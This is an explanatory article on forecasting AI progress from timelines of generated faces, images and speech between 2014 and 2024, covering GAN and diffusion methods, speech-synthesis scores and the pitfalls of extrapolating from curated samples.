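# Forecasting AI progress from generated faces, voices and images, 2014 to 2024

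## The timeline of generated faces and the argument built on it

A timeline of generated faces is a row of computer-generated portraits of people who do not exist, arranged by date. Researchers, journalists and forecasters use these timelines as evidence of how fast artificial intelligence (AI) is improving. The best-known one was posted on Twitter on 15 January 2019 by Ian Goodfellow, the machine-learning researcher who invented the technique used to make all five of its faces. Its caption was "4.5 years of GAN progress on face generation". GAN is short for generative adversarial network, a program that learns to make pictures by competing with a second program that tries to tell them from real ones. The 2014 face on the left is a grey blur with visible eyes, while the 2018 face on the right passes at a glance for a colour photograph.

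Goodfellow linked the paper behind each face, and Mathpix's *Generative Adversarial Networks*, an introduction to the technique, preserves the links. They lead to his paper from June 2014 and to papers from November 2015, June 2016, October 2017 and December 2018. The last two came from researchers at the chip maker Nvidia, who called their generators Progressive GAN and StyleGAN.

Eleven months before the post, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) had published a row of faces from four of the five papers, one for each year from 2014 to 2017. Their report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, covers how criminals, terrorists and states might abuse the technology. Goodfellow's lecture slides, *Introduction to GANs* (2018), showed the same four years under the title "3.5 Years of Progress on Faces" and credited Brundage and colleagues. The image in the post is therefore probably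 their figure with a fifth face added.

### What people used the pictures to argue

In his caption, Goodfellow claimed progress but made no forecast, though readers took the row of faces as a measure of speed. The computer-science blogger acolyer (2019) wrote in *Large scale GAN training for high fidelity natural image synthesis* that the posts "really bring home how fast things are improving".

Brundage and colleagues set their row of generated faces beside a chart of image recognition, in which the best systems had gone from labelling about 70% of pictures correctly to 98%, past a human benchmark of 95%. They found the progress in image generation more remarkable. AI systems could now make images "nearly indistinguishable from photographs", where a few years earlier the results had been "crude and obviously unrealistic". They concluded that people could use synthetic images, text and audio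 to impersonate others online or to sway public opinion. More broadly, they argued that because the techniques were recent and often general-purpose, the gains could count as "early indicators of the potential of AI", and that competence at many more security-relevant tasks would not be surprising.

They took back much of this in their next paragraph, writing that readers should not expect much near-term progress on any given task and that much of robotics had changed far less over the decade. Researchers also often study tasks because they are tractable, so rapid progress on the most studied tasks means less than it seems to.

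Coverage of the report conveyed its row of faces better than its caveats. Paste's *10 Harrowing Examples from a New Report* left "nearly" out of its heading, "AI Can Produce Images That Are Indistinguishable from Photos", though the full sentence appeared underneath. The trade site SecureWorld called the row "an amazing progression" and said that complete fakery of a person in video, photos and speech was possible within five years. Brundage and colleagues had set five years as the limit of their report's scope, and they described their scenarios as illustrations rather than definitive forecasts.

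The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021*, part of a series that tracks the field, later extended the row of faces to 2020 and called them a "visceral example" of progress, but drew a different lesson from them. It concluded that by 2018 the faces were already so good that people had trouble judging further progress by eye, and that the field needed new ways to evaluate it.

### The argument in steps

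Hardly anybody writes the forecasting argument out in full. The news site Futurism came close in an article on StyleGAN (2018), which compared the new faces with the distorted ones that the same Nvidia group had produced a year earlier and concluded: "At this rate, they could become indistinguishable from reality." Spelled out, the reasoning is roughly this:

1. The quality of generated faces rose fast.
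2. The rise was steady, so there is a rate to speak of.
3. The causes of the rise persist.
4. There is room left to improve.
5. Therefore quality will keep rising.

Some people go further and argue that AI in general will advance at a similar pace. This assumes that generating faces is a typical AI task. In *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Carlini gave a counterexample by comparing three years of GAN faces with six years of "less impressive" results in his own branch of machine learning.

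Moving from the first four lines to the fifth is extrapolation, which means assuming that a pattern found in data from one period will hold in a later period for which there are no data yet. Extrapolating a trend line requires numbers to fit it to and a reason to think that whatever produced the trend will continue to do so.

The pictures alone supply the first premise and perhaps a hint of the second. They contain no information about causes. Brundage and colleagues credited recent gains across AI to growing computing power, better algorithms, shared software, larger datasets and commercial investment, and a forecaster could reasonably expect most of those to last. A reader who looked only at GANs might have been less sure. When acolyer went looking for the source of the "stunning rate of progress", he found a larger network plus a clever collection of known tricks. To him it felt like "the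 upper slopes of an 's'-curve", the shape of a process that starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. (He added that he could well be wrong.)

Later developments fit both readings. Goodfellow said in an interview, *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs* (Bauman, 2025), that GANs are no longer the state of the art, partly because it is hard to train one network inside the training of another, and that simpler ideas replaced them. Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from an image step by step, are the main successor. Image quality kept rising, but not through the method in the 2019 row. Someone who had defended premise 3 by pointing to a stream of better GANs would have reached the right conclusion for a bad reason, and would have had no warning if no successor had arrived.

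### What "quality" can mean

A generator is a trained model that produces new images or sound. *Deep Generative Models* (Courville, 2018) describes how such a model learns from samples to represent a data distribution, which is the pattern of what is common and what is rare in, say, a collection of portraits. It can then produce new samples that follow the same pattern. The GANs in Goodfellow's row generated faces from random numbers, without instructions from the user.

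"Quality" in the premises above conflates several properties of such a model. One is realism, which is how hard it is for a specified judge, under specified conditions, to tell generated samples from real ones. The judge and conditions matter because a face that fools someone scrolling on a phone may not fool a forensic examiner who has a large screen and ten minutes to study it. Another property is prompt adherence, which is how fully the output shows what the prompt asked for. It applies only to generators that take a request in words (the prompt). If someone asks for a red-haired woman holding three oranges and gets a flawless picture of her holding two, the picture is perfectly realistic but does not fully adhere to the prompt.

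Suppose the picture has all three oranges, but the user wants to turn the woman's head without changing who she is. That requires control, which is another separate capability. StyleGAN (2018) was partly an advance in control. ZME Science (2018) quotes its developers on how the network separates pose and identity from incidental detail such as freckles and hair, so that a user can adjust them at different scales. But Open Culture's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Realistic Photos of People, None of Whom Actually Exist* (2018) cites a caution from James Vincent of The Verge that nobody could yet alter any image however they liked with the same fidelity, and that expertise and time remained serious constraints.

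A natural way to test realism is to show people a mixture of real and generated faces, ask which are which, and count the share of correct answers, known as detection accuracy. When half the faces are real, a viewer who cannot tell them apart will score about 50%, which is called "guessing level". The even split matters because if 80% of the faces were real, a viewer who answered "real" every time would score 80% with no skill. The theory of GANs has the same end point. Goodfellow explained to Bauman that when the generator is perfect, the second network can do no better than a coin toss on every image.

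A detection test also cannot measure any improvement beyond the point where viewers are guessing. PetaPixel's *These Portraits Were Made by AI* (December 2018) already said that most people might not be able to spot the fakes, even up close. A more impressive final face in the row therefore strengthens premise 1 but weakens premise 4, at least for portraits judged by ordinary viewers. If there is room left for improvement, it must be mostly in other subjects, in images judged by experts, or in prompt adherence or control, none of which the row of faces shows.

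### Why a row of samples is weak data

Every face in the row was chosen, usually more than once. The Progressive GAN paper (2017) describes the portraits in its main figure as "selected", in a passage that Wang (2018) reproduces on a lecture slide in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation*. Whoever builds a timeline then chooses which papers to include and one face from each; the AI Index labels its faces "best-in-class examples". Choosing the best faces is defensible for showing what a generator can do at its best, but it distorts the trend if the selection was stricter in some years than in others. Readers can't check this from Goodfellow's caption or from that of Brundage and colleagues.

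A single good face also doesn't show how varied the generator's output is. GANs are prone to mode collapse, a fault in which they produce only a few kinds of image. Users can also deliberately give up variety for better-looking images. In the large GAN that acolyer reviewed, the researchers restricted the random input to the middle of its range, which had come up most often in training, and got better individual images but less variety.

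The task was also narrow. Each network made only faces, which were centred and filled the frame, with the eyes in roughly the same place every time, so the generator had little to learn about layout. Futurism noted that the cats from StyleGAN (2018) "didn't turn out quite as well". The network that acolyer wrote about handled many kinds of object. Its dogs looked very good, but its butterfly was slightly off and its burger contained a piece of lettuce that turned into melted cheese. A timeline of generated burgers would have shown less progress over the same years.

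The skill of the generators is not the only thing that changes along the row. The first face is small and grey, while Progressive GAN (2017) worked in colour at 1024 × 1024 pixels. Part of that difference is a real achievement, since large images are hard to generate, but part comes from the training photographs. acolyer (2018) explains in *Progressive growing of GANs for improved quality, stability, and variation* that the existing collection of celebrity pictures ranged from 43 × 55 pixels to 6732 × 8984, so the Nvidia team first had to build a clean set of 30,000 images at full size. He also points out that the generator had copied some apparent flaws in its output from the training images. Even comparisons within a single paper have this problem. A figure of generated bedrooms on Wang's slides shows two earlier methods at 128 × 128 beside the new one at 256 × 256, which has four times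 as many pixels.

The most serious problem with extrapolating from the row of five faces is that it has no scale. It shows only that each face looks better than the one before. Many sets of scores fit that order. With scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, progress looks steady. With 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, it is accelerating, and with 10, 50, 80, 95 and 99, it has nearly stopped. The pictures give no reason to prefer one of these sets, and the three imply very different sixth faces. Premise 2 therefore has no definite meaning until someone supplies a measure.

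The time axis is also imprecise. The five faces are evenly spaced, but the linked papers are dated 17, 7, 16 and 14 months apart. The AI Index labels some columns with the year a paper first appeared online but credits the same papers with a later year of publication. A one-year discrepancy is large because the whole record covers only four and a half years.

Researchers in the field knew about the measurement problem at the time. Three months after Goodfellow's post, Odena (2019) opened *Open Questions about Generative Adversarial Networks* with a similar row of images of objects, and agreed that practical improvements were arriving almost too fast to follow. But he added that there had been less progress by other metrics, and that there was still "widespread disagreement about how GANs should be evaluated".

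These faults don't refute premise 1, because the first and last faces differ too much for the choice of images to plausibly explain all of the difference. People can also build better timelines. In *The progress of AI art*, Belshaw quotes a comparison of two images made a year apart from the same prompt, "Donald Trump and Barack Obama playing basketball". The first is a blob of flesh and the second is close to a photograph. Using the same prompt removes the change of task, but the comparison still has only one image per year and no scale for measuring improvement.

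### The order of work

A forecaster who wants more than an impression has to replace the row of faces with a record of when each generator appeared, its resolution, its training data, and how its samples were chosen. The record should cover faces and other images first, then synthetic speech. The forecaster then needs a measure of realism. Automatic scores are easy to compute and available for many generators, while studies with human judges are closer to what "looks real" means. It helps to know where the two disagree before fitting anything to either.

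A forecaster should examine what caused the gains before fitting a curve to them, because the causes determine how far the curve can reasonably be extended. The forecaster can then fit a trend to the data up to some date and score it on later data, which is called a holdout test. Forecasts published at the time are also useful, since their errors give some idea of how large the forecaster's own errors are likely to be. Conclusions about AI in general should come last, because they are subject to every uncertainty in the forecast about images and speech, and also depend on whether progress in those areas resembles progress in other areas of AI.

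## Assembling the record: faces and images

The table below lists the generators that advanced the record between 2014 and 2024, with each one's task and image size. Dates are those of the papers, except for Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1, which are dated by month of release. Sizes are in pixels and describe each generator's usual output for the listed task.

| Date | Generator | Task | Output size | What changed |
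|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | Original GAN | Faces | Small, grey | Two networks training against each other |
| Nov 2015 | DCGAN | Faces, bedrooms | 64 × 64 (bedrooms) | A convolutional design that trained stably |
| June 2016 | CoGAN | Matched pairs of faces | 128 × 128 | Two GANs with shared layers |
| Oct 2017 | Progressive GAN | Faces | 1024 × 1024 | Networks that grow during training |
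| Sept 2018 | BigGAN | Objects, by category | Up to 512 × 512 | Much larger networks and batches |
| Dec 2018 | StyleGAN | Faces | 1024 × 1024 | Styles and noise at every layer |
| Dec 2019 | StyleGAN2 | Faces | 1024 × 1024 | No more blobs or stuck teeth |
| Feb 2021 | DALL·E | Anything, from text | 256 × 256 | Text and image as one sequence |
| June 2021 | StyleGAN3 | Faces | 1024 × 1024 | Fine detail that moves with the face |
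| Dec 2021 | Latent diffusion | Anything, from text | 256 × 256 | Denoising of a compressed image |
| Apr 2022 | DALL·E 2 | Anything, from text | 1024 × 1024 | Diffusion in place of DALL·E's sequence |
| May 2022 | Imagen | Anything, from text | 1024 × 1024 | A large language model to encode the prompt |
| Aug 2022 | Stable Diffusion | Anything, from text | 512 × 512 | Latent diffusion that anyone could download |
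| July 2023 | SDXL | Anything, from text | 1024 × 1024 | A larger denoising network |
| Oct 2023 | DALL·E 3 | Anything, from text | 1024 × 1024 or wider | Training on detailed captions |
| Mar 2024 | Stable Diffusion 3 | Anything, from text | 1024 × 1024 | A transformer as the denoising network |
| Aug 2024 | FLUX.1 | Anything, from text | Up to about 2 million pixels | A larger transformer of the same kind |
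| Aug 2024 | Imagen 3 | Anything, from text | 1024 × 1024 | Latent diffusion aimed at long prompts |

Nvidia's researchers built Progressive GAN and the three StyleGANs. OpenAI made the DALL·E series, and Google made the Imagen series. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion and SDXL. Black Forest Labs, founded by several of the researchers behind latent diffusion, released FLUX.1.

### How a GAN learns

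Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compared their two networks to counterfeiters and police. The generator, $G$, turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image $G(z)$. The discriminator, $D$, takes an image $x$ and returns the probability that it came from the training photographs. Both networks work on the same quantity, which the discriminator tries to raise and the generator tries to lower:

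$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log D(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log\left(1 - D(G(z))\right)\right]$$

The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, over real images in the first term and over generated ones in the second. The total is about −0.21 if the discriminator always gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, and about −1.39 if it can do no better than 0.5.

One round of training goes as follows:

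1. Generate a batch of images from random numbers, and draw an equal number of real photographs.
2. Have the discriminator score them all, then adjust its weights slightly so that the total rises.
3. Generate a fresh batch and have the discriminator score it.
4. Work backwards through the discriminator to find which changes to the generator would lower the total, and make a small change in that direction.

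The generator never receives a photograph. It learns about faces only through the discriminator's reactions.

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the generator can push the total no lower than −log 4 (the −1.39 above), and that it reaches this minimum only when its images follow exactly the same distribution as the real ones. The proof assumes that the networks have unlimited capacity and that the discriminator is optimal in every round. In practice, the researchers trained each network one small step at a time, because training the discriminator to completion in every round would have taken too much computation.

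Real training can go wrong in ways that the proof rules out. At the start, the images are so bad that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty. The second term then goes flat, leaving the generator almost nothing to learn from. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore had the generator maximise $\log D(G(z))$, which has the same end point but gives a stronger signal early on. Mode collapse can also occur if the generator trains too long without enough updates to the discriminator.

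A forecaster also can't use the training total to measure quality, because it depends on how good the discriminator is, and every GAN has its own.

### Faces, 2014 to 2021

The original GAN was not clearly the best face generator of its day. Goodfellow and colleagues did not claim that its samples were better than those of existing methods. They estimated how well each model fitted faces held back from training, and their GAN scored 2057, while a stacked autoencoder, an older type of network, scored 2110. The margins of error overlap, and they warned that the estimate was unreliable for data as complex as images. Still, the grey face at the left of the famous row is only the first from one method, and may not be the best that anyone could generate in 2014.

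Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, set out to build GANs from convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across every part of an image and were already standard in image recognition. Earlier attempts had failed because training was unstable. After trying many designs, they found a set of rules that worked on several datasets. They called one of these critical, the use of batch normalisation, which rescales the inputs to each unit to have an average of zero and a standard spread. It stopped deep generators from collapsing every sample to a single point. Applying it to every layer made training oscillate, so they left it out of the generator's last layer and the discriminator's first.

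The 2016 face in Goodfellow's row comes from work on a different problem. In *Coupled Generative Adversarial Networks*, Liu and Tuzel (2016) wanted to generate matched pairs of pictures, such as the same imaginary person with and without glasses, after training on photographs that contained no such pairs. They trained two GANs side by side and made them share the layers that determine the broad content of an image, so that both generated the same person with different details. In their quantitative tests, on handwritten digits, they counted how many pixels agreed between the two halves of a pair, which does not measure realism. A GAN built only to make convincing portraits might have produced a more realistic face that year.

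The largest visible jump came in October 2017, when Karras, Aila and colleagues introduced Progressive GAN. Large images are hard for GANs because the extra pixels make fakes easier for the discriminator to spot. When it can spot them too easily, the directions it passes back to the generator can be more or less random. Large images also need more memory, so researchers have to train on smaller batches, which makes training even less stable.

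Karras, Aila and colleagues started with pictures of 4 × 4 pixels. They trained the generator and discriminator until the discriminator had processed 800,000 real images, then added layers for 8 × 8 pixels. They faded the new layers in over the next 800,000 images to avoid disrupting what the networks had already learned, then trained for another 800,000 with the layers fully in place. They repeated this at each doubling up to 1024 × 1024. The networks therefore learned the overall structure of a face before details such as pores and eyelashes. The group estimated that growing the networks also made training at full size about five times faster.

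They wrote that there was still "a long way to true photorealism", though convincing realism might be within reach for their celebrity portraits. They also mentioned that another researcher had already published million-pixel GAN images on a different dataset, but with much less variety and lower quality, so pixel count alone would have been a poor guide to progress even then.

In Progressive GAN, the random numbers enter only at the bottom layer, and everything in the picture has to derive from them. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) traced two faults to this arrangement.

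Some details of a face, such as the position of single hairs, ought to be random. A generator that receives random input only at the start has to produce further randomness from its earlier calculations, which uses up capacity and often leaves visible repeating patterns. StyleGAN adds new noise at every layer, which keeps incidental detail separate from pose and identity. Removing the noise gives the face a smooth, painted look.

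The other fault was that features got tangled together. Suppose the training photographs include no long-haired men. The random numbers follow a fixed distribution, so the generator has to warp the path from numbers to faces until that combination disappears, and a small change in the numbers may then alter several features at once. StyleGAN first passes the numbers through a separate eight-layer network, whose output can follow whatever distribution suits the data. That output then sets a "style" at each layer of the generator, by the rule

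$$\text{AdaIN}(x_i, y) = y_{s,i}\,\frac{x_i - \mu(x_i)}{\sigma(x_i)} + y_{b,i}$$

Here $x_i$ is one of the layer's feature maps, a grid of numbers that records where some visual feature occurs. The rule subtracts the map's mean $\mu$, divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$, then rescales and shifts the result with two values from the style. Styles at the coarse layers control pose and the shape of the face, while styles at the fine layers mostly affect colour.

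The same rule caused StyleGAN's best-known defect, a blob resembling a water droplet that appeared in most of its images. Rescaling every map separately destroys information about their relative strengths. Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, suspected that the generator had learned to get around this by producing one intense spot, which dominated a map's statistics and so let the generator set the strength of everything else in the map. When they removed the rescaling, the droplets vanished. For StyleGAN2 they replaced it with a gentler version based on the statistics they expected on average, which kept the control over styles.

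The StyleGAN2 paper found that progressive growing also caused flaws in the images. Each resolution had temporarily served as the final output during training, so the generator had learned to put as much fine detail as possible into each. As a head turned, its teeth could stay lined up with the camera and then jump to a new position. StyleGAN2 replaced growing with a fixed network that adds contributions from every resolution. Measuring these contributions showed that an intermediate version was really producing sharpened 512 × 512 images in a 1024 × 1024 frame, so the researchers doubled the number of feature maps in the higher-resolution layers.

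Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2021) addressed a subtler kind of sticking with StyleGAN3. Their paper, *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks*, showed that hair and fur in StyleGAN2's output stayed fixed to pixel positions while the head moved underneath, because the generator used faint traces of the pixel grid to position details. They redesigned its signal processing to remove those traces, with video and animation in mind. On still images they claimed only to match StyleGAN2 on the field's standard automatic score, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures.

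Second-hand histories can lose that distinction. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, captions its table of StyleGAN3 results as showing an improvement in FID over StyleGAN2. StyleGAN3's still images may even have been a step backwards. *Efficient Image Generation with Variadic Attention Heads* (2022) judged a StyleGAN3 face to have higher fidelity than faces from the other networks it examined, but found banding on the skin of nearly every face in Nvidia's own curated selection. It did not find the pattern in StyleGAN2 samples.

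Portraits therefore improved greatly up to 2019, and after that the Nvidia group worked mainly on fixing faults that show in motion. A row of still faces extending to 2021 would make it look as though progress had stopped.

### From portraits to pictures of anything

Generators of varied scenes lagged well behind generators of faces. Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) described high-resolution, diverse samples from complex datasets as "an elusive goal" at a time when Progressive GAN was already making megapixel portraits. They trained BigGAN, the large GAN that acolyer reviewed, on ImageNet, a set of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, and the user chose which category to generate. *Generative Adversarial Networks in Computer Vision* (2019), a survey, gives BigGAN's image sizes as 128, 256 and 512 pixels square. StyleGAN2 made faces at 1024 × 1024, but cats, churches and horses at only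 256 × 256.

DALL·E (2021) let users ask for a picture in their own words. It used a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, rather than a GAN or a diffusion model. Ramesh and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, first trained a network to compress a 256 × 256 picture into a 32 × 32 grid of tokens, each with 8,192 possible values. They then trained the transformer to predict a sequence of up to 256 text tokens followed by the 1,024 image tokens, one token at a time. To make a new picture, DALL·E starts from the text, predicts the image tokens in order and decodes them into pixels. The compression was necessary because using raw pixel values would have made the image sequence 192 times as long.

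*From paintbrush to pixel* (2023), a review of AI art, explains that "zero-shot" in the DALL·E paper's title means the model could respond to descriptions that were not in its training data. No face GAN could do anything similar. But DALL·E's pictures had one-sixteenth as many pixels as StyleGAN's portraits.

### How a diffusion model works

Diffusion models took over text-to-image generation within about a year of DALL·E, but the idea was older. Radford, Metz and Chintala mentioned an early version in one sentence of their 2015 DCGAN paper, in a list of rival methods.

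Training starts by ruining pictures. Take a training image $x_0$ and mix in random noise $\varepsilon$ in small steps, often a thousand of them, until nothing recognisable remains. There is no need to go through the steps one by one, because a single formula gives the result after $t$ of them:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last. When it is 0.25, for example, the image has a weight of 0.5 and the noise about 0.87.

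A network $\varepsilon_\theta$ then learns to identify the noise. It receives the noisy image, the step number and an encoding $c$ of the caption. Training reduces the squared difference between the noise it predicts and the noise that went in:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Each training example uses a random image and a random step, so the network is trained at every level of noise. A diffusion model has no opposing network, and the correct answer is known exactly and does not change as the model improves. Training therefore avoids the instability that GAN researchers had spent years trying to control.

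To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise. The network predicts the noise in the image, and the program subtracts a little of it, usually adds back a smaller amount of fresh noise, and repeats. Broad shapes emerge first and fine texture last. This is slower than using a GAN, because one picture takes dozens or hundreds of passes through the network, while a GAN needs only one.

The caption steers each of these passes, but often too weakly. Most generators therefore use a trick called classifier-free guidance. During training, the developers leave out some captions so that the network also learns to denoise without one. When generating, it makes one prediction with the prompt and one without (written $\varnothing$), and the program exaggerates the difference:

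$$\hat\varepsilon = \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing) + w\left[\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing)\right]$$

With $w = 1$ this is the ordinary prediction for the prompt. Higher values make pictures match the prompt more closely but vary less. Values that are too high tend to make pictures look oversaturated and artificial.

Latent diffusion (2021) reduced the computation needed by adding noise to a compressed version of the picture. Stable Diffusion (2022) works on a grid of 64 × 64 positions with four numbers each, a forty-eighth of the numbers in the full picture, and a second network expands the finished grid into a 512 × 512 image. Borji (2022), in *Generated Faces in the Wild*, notes that Stable Diffusion could run on a graphics card with 10 gigabytes of memory, so people outside the large laboratories could use it and publish the images they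 made.

### Where the curves join

In the table, output size grows from 64 pixels square in 2015 to 1024 in 2017, drops to 256 with DALL·E in 2021 and returns to 1024 in 2022. Size is only a crude measure of quality, but it drops where the task changes. The decade has separate curves for portraits and for pictures of any subject, with a short third curve between them for BigGAN's category pictures.

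Borji's study supports the claim that face quality fell in the move from specialised portrait models to general image generators. He gave Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 2 everyday captions that mentioned people, added a public collection of Midjourney images, and ran a face detector over the results to get 15,076 generated faces. He wrote that they generally looked very good, but not as good as faces from portrait models such as StyleGAN. The generators did worst on eyeglasses, eyeballs, profiles and partly hidden faces.

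This is only moderately strong evidence. Borji compared the faces with StyleGAN's by eye and did not include that comparison in his measurements. His faces were also small parts of busy scenes, with few pixels each, while a StyleGAN face fills the frame. DALL·E 2 may have been held back on purpose, since Borji lists OpenAI's safeguards against memorising real people's faces among the possible reasons for its weaker results. People had also begun to judge the field by a harder task. No generator had got worse, and StyleGAN2 still made the same portraits in 2022 as it had in 2019.

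Progress on that task was fast. Borji describes DALL·E 2 as more realistic than DALL·E and capable of higher resolution, and the papers introducing the two models are 14 months apart. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) report in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* that by 2024 diffusion models could produce pictures that seem indistinguishable from photographs, though many still contained distorted hands, impossible grips or shadows that didn't match the scene. These faults rarely arise in centred portraits without hands.

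Kamali and colleagues print their own row of example images from 2014 to 2024 to illustrate the "increasing complexity" of generated images, which is a safer description than a steady rise in realism. A forecaster who fits one line through such a row mixes changes in portraits with changes in text-to-image generation. A line fitted to portraits alone would level off around 2019 and would not predict what came next. A line fitted to text-to-image generators alone would start in 2021 and rise steeply, but it would be based on less than four years of data.

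We can connect the two curves by testing the newer text-to-image generators on the older task of producing faces. *Finding AI-Generated Faces in the Wild* (2023) came close to this when it used Stable Diffusion to generate 300 photos for each of 30 descriptions of young, middle-aged and older people from several ethnic groups. The photos were for training a detector, but researchers could compare similar ones with StyleGAN2's portraits to see when text-to-image generators caught up.

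### Rules for a fair record

A record should follow one task throughout. Neither CoGAN's matched pairs nor faces cropped from street scenes belong in a series about portraits unless the forecaster marks them as a different task. With text-to-image generators, the prompts are part of the task. Kamali and colleagues sorted their pictures into close-up portraits, full figures, posed groups and candid groups because they expected difficulty to rise in that order. A series that moves from portraits to candid groups could show no progress even if the generators had improved a great deal.

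The record should also show every picture at the same size and list each generator's full output size in a separate column. Shrinking a picture hides faults in skin and hair, so comparisons at a small common size can make later generators look more alike than they are. Studies don't always use a generator's normal output size. *Finding AI-Generated Faces in the Wild* used SDXL at 768 × 768, although SDXL normally produces 1024 × 1024. StyleGAN2's developers found that even the official size can be larger than the detail in the picture justifies.

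Samples should be random draws, with "random" defined exactly in the record. Goodfellow and colleagues described the samples in their 2014 paper as "fair random draws, not cherry-picked". The main portraits in the Progressive GAN paper were selected. If the faces in Goodfellow's row came from those two sets of images, the row compares a random face with a chosen one and exaggerates the improvement by an unknown amount.

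Labels such as "uncurated" also need checking. Karras, Laine and Aila used that word for a figure of StyleGAN faces, but they had traded variety for looks, as BigGAN's developers had. They turned this off when they computed their scores. Guidance has a similar effect in a diffusion model, so the record needs the guidance weight $w$. Some generators also select images automatically. *Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024) describes how CogView, a Chinese-language counterpart of DALL·E, produced several pictures, ranked them by how well they matched the text and kept the best.

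Selecting images can suit a study's purpose but bias a trend built from them. Kamali and colleagues made more than 3,000 images and kept 450, at most 15%, that did not look fake at first glance, because they wanted hard cases for their viewers. The discarded images are equally part of what the generators could produce in 2024, so a trend in typical quality must include both groups. A trend in the best achievable quality requires only that the rate of selection stay constant.

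The record also needs one rule for dates, because mixing paper dates with release dates can make progress look faster or slower even when the images are the same. OpenAI showed DALL·E on its blog in January 2021 and published the paper in February, so the choice of date hardly matters there. The gap is longer for latent diffusion. The paper appeared in December 2021, a conference published it in 2022, and the public got Stable Diffusion in August 2022. The eight months from first paper to public release are about a fifth of the time between DALL·E and FLUX.1. Paper dates suit a forecast of what researchers can do, and release dates suit a forecast of what the public will encounter.

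For generators that run only on a company's servers, the record also needs the version and the date of generation. A company can change such a generator without renaming it, and Kamali and colleagues used two versions of Midjourney, V5 and V6, in one study.

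## Assembling the record: synthetic speech

Speech researchers routinely collected scores, which the rows of faces lacked. They asked listeners to rate generated speech and real recordings in the same test, so a forecaster can see how far each generator's ratings fell below those of a human speaker.

The table below lists the main English results by date of paper. The mean opinion score (MOS) is the average rating from listeners who hear one clip at a time and score it from 1 to 5. For comparative MOS (CMOS), listeners hear a generated clip next to a recording and score the difference from −3 to 3, where a negative score means they preferred the recording. LibriSpeech and VCTK are public collections of English speech.

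| Date | Generator | Voice | How it makes sound | Score against recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2016 | WaveNet | One studio voice | One audio sample at a time | MOS 4.21 against 4.55 |
| Dec 2017 | Tacotron 2 | One studio voice | A spectrogram, then audio samples | MOS 4.53 against 4.58; CMOS −0.27 |
| May 2022 | NaturalSpeech | One reader | A compressed description, then the whole waveform | MOS 4.56 against 4.58; CMOS −0.01 |
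| Jan 2023 | VALL-E | Any voice, from 3 seconds | Audio codes | CMOS −0.17 (LibriSpeech), +0.04 (VCTK) |
| June 2024 | VALL-E 2 | Any voice, from a short recording | Audio codes | CMOS +0.03 (LibriSpeech) |

Google's researchers built WaveNet and Tacotron 2, and Microsoft's built the other three.

### How each generator makes sound

*WaveNet* (van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues, 2016) describes the two main methods that came before it. In concatenative synthesis, developers record one speaker at length, and a program builds each new sentence by joining small units of those recordings. Each unit is real speech, but the joins can cause audible faults. In statistical parametric synthesis, a model predicts numbers that describe features such as pitch and the shape of the vocal tract for every 5 milliseconds of speech, and a program called a vocoder turns those numbers into sound. This method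 takes less storage and makes the voice easier to change, but the speech often sounds muffled.

WaveNet works on the sound wave itself. Digital audio is a long list of numbers, called audio samples, which give the height of the wave at each instant. WaveNet generates 16,000 of them for every second of speech, each one based on those before it:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T \mid h)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},h)$$

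Here $x_t$ is the audio sample at step $t$, and $h$ is information about the text, such as which speech sound is due and which syllables carry stress. At each step the network assigns a probability to each of 256 possible values. The program picks one and feeds it back as input for the next step. A ten-second clip takes 160,000 steps.

The text-reading version of WaveNet could use only the previous 240 milliseconds of audio, but pitch patterns extend over a whole sentence. As a result, it sometimes stressed the wrong word until the researchers added a separate model to predict pitch. A WaveNet given no text produced smooth babble with realistic intonation.

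WaveNet still needed elaborate software to analyse the text first. In *Tacotron*, Wang, Skerry-Ryan and colleagues (2017) trained a single network to generate speech directly from written characters. Tacotron predicts a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each frequency is at each moment, and a standard algorithm then converts this into sound. The algorithm left audible flaws. In *Natural TTS Synthesis by Conditioning WaveNet on Mel Spectrogram Predictions*, Shen, Pang and colleagues (2017) replaced it with a modified WaveNet and named the result Tacotron 2. Its first network predicts the strength of 80 frequency bands for every 12.5 milliseconds of speech, with the bands spaced roughly as human hearing separates them. The WaveNet then generates the audio samples from these predictions.

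The first network's predicted spectrograms are smoother than real ones, and a WaveNet trained on real spectrograms scored only 4.36 when given the predicted ones. Training it on predicted spectrograms raised the score to 4.53.

In *NaturalSpeech*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2022) tried to reduce mismatches of this kind by training all parts of the system together. During training, one network compresses a recording into a short description, and another rebuilds the waveform from that description. The rest of the system learns to predict a matching description from the text. For new text, there is no recording to compress, so the system uses the predicted description instead.

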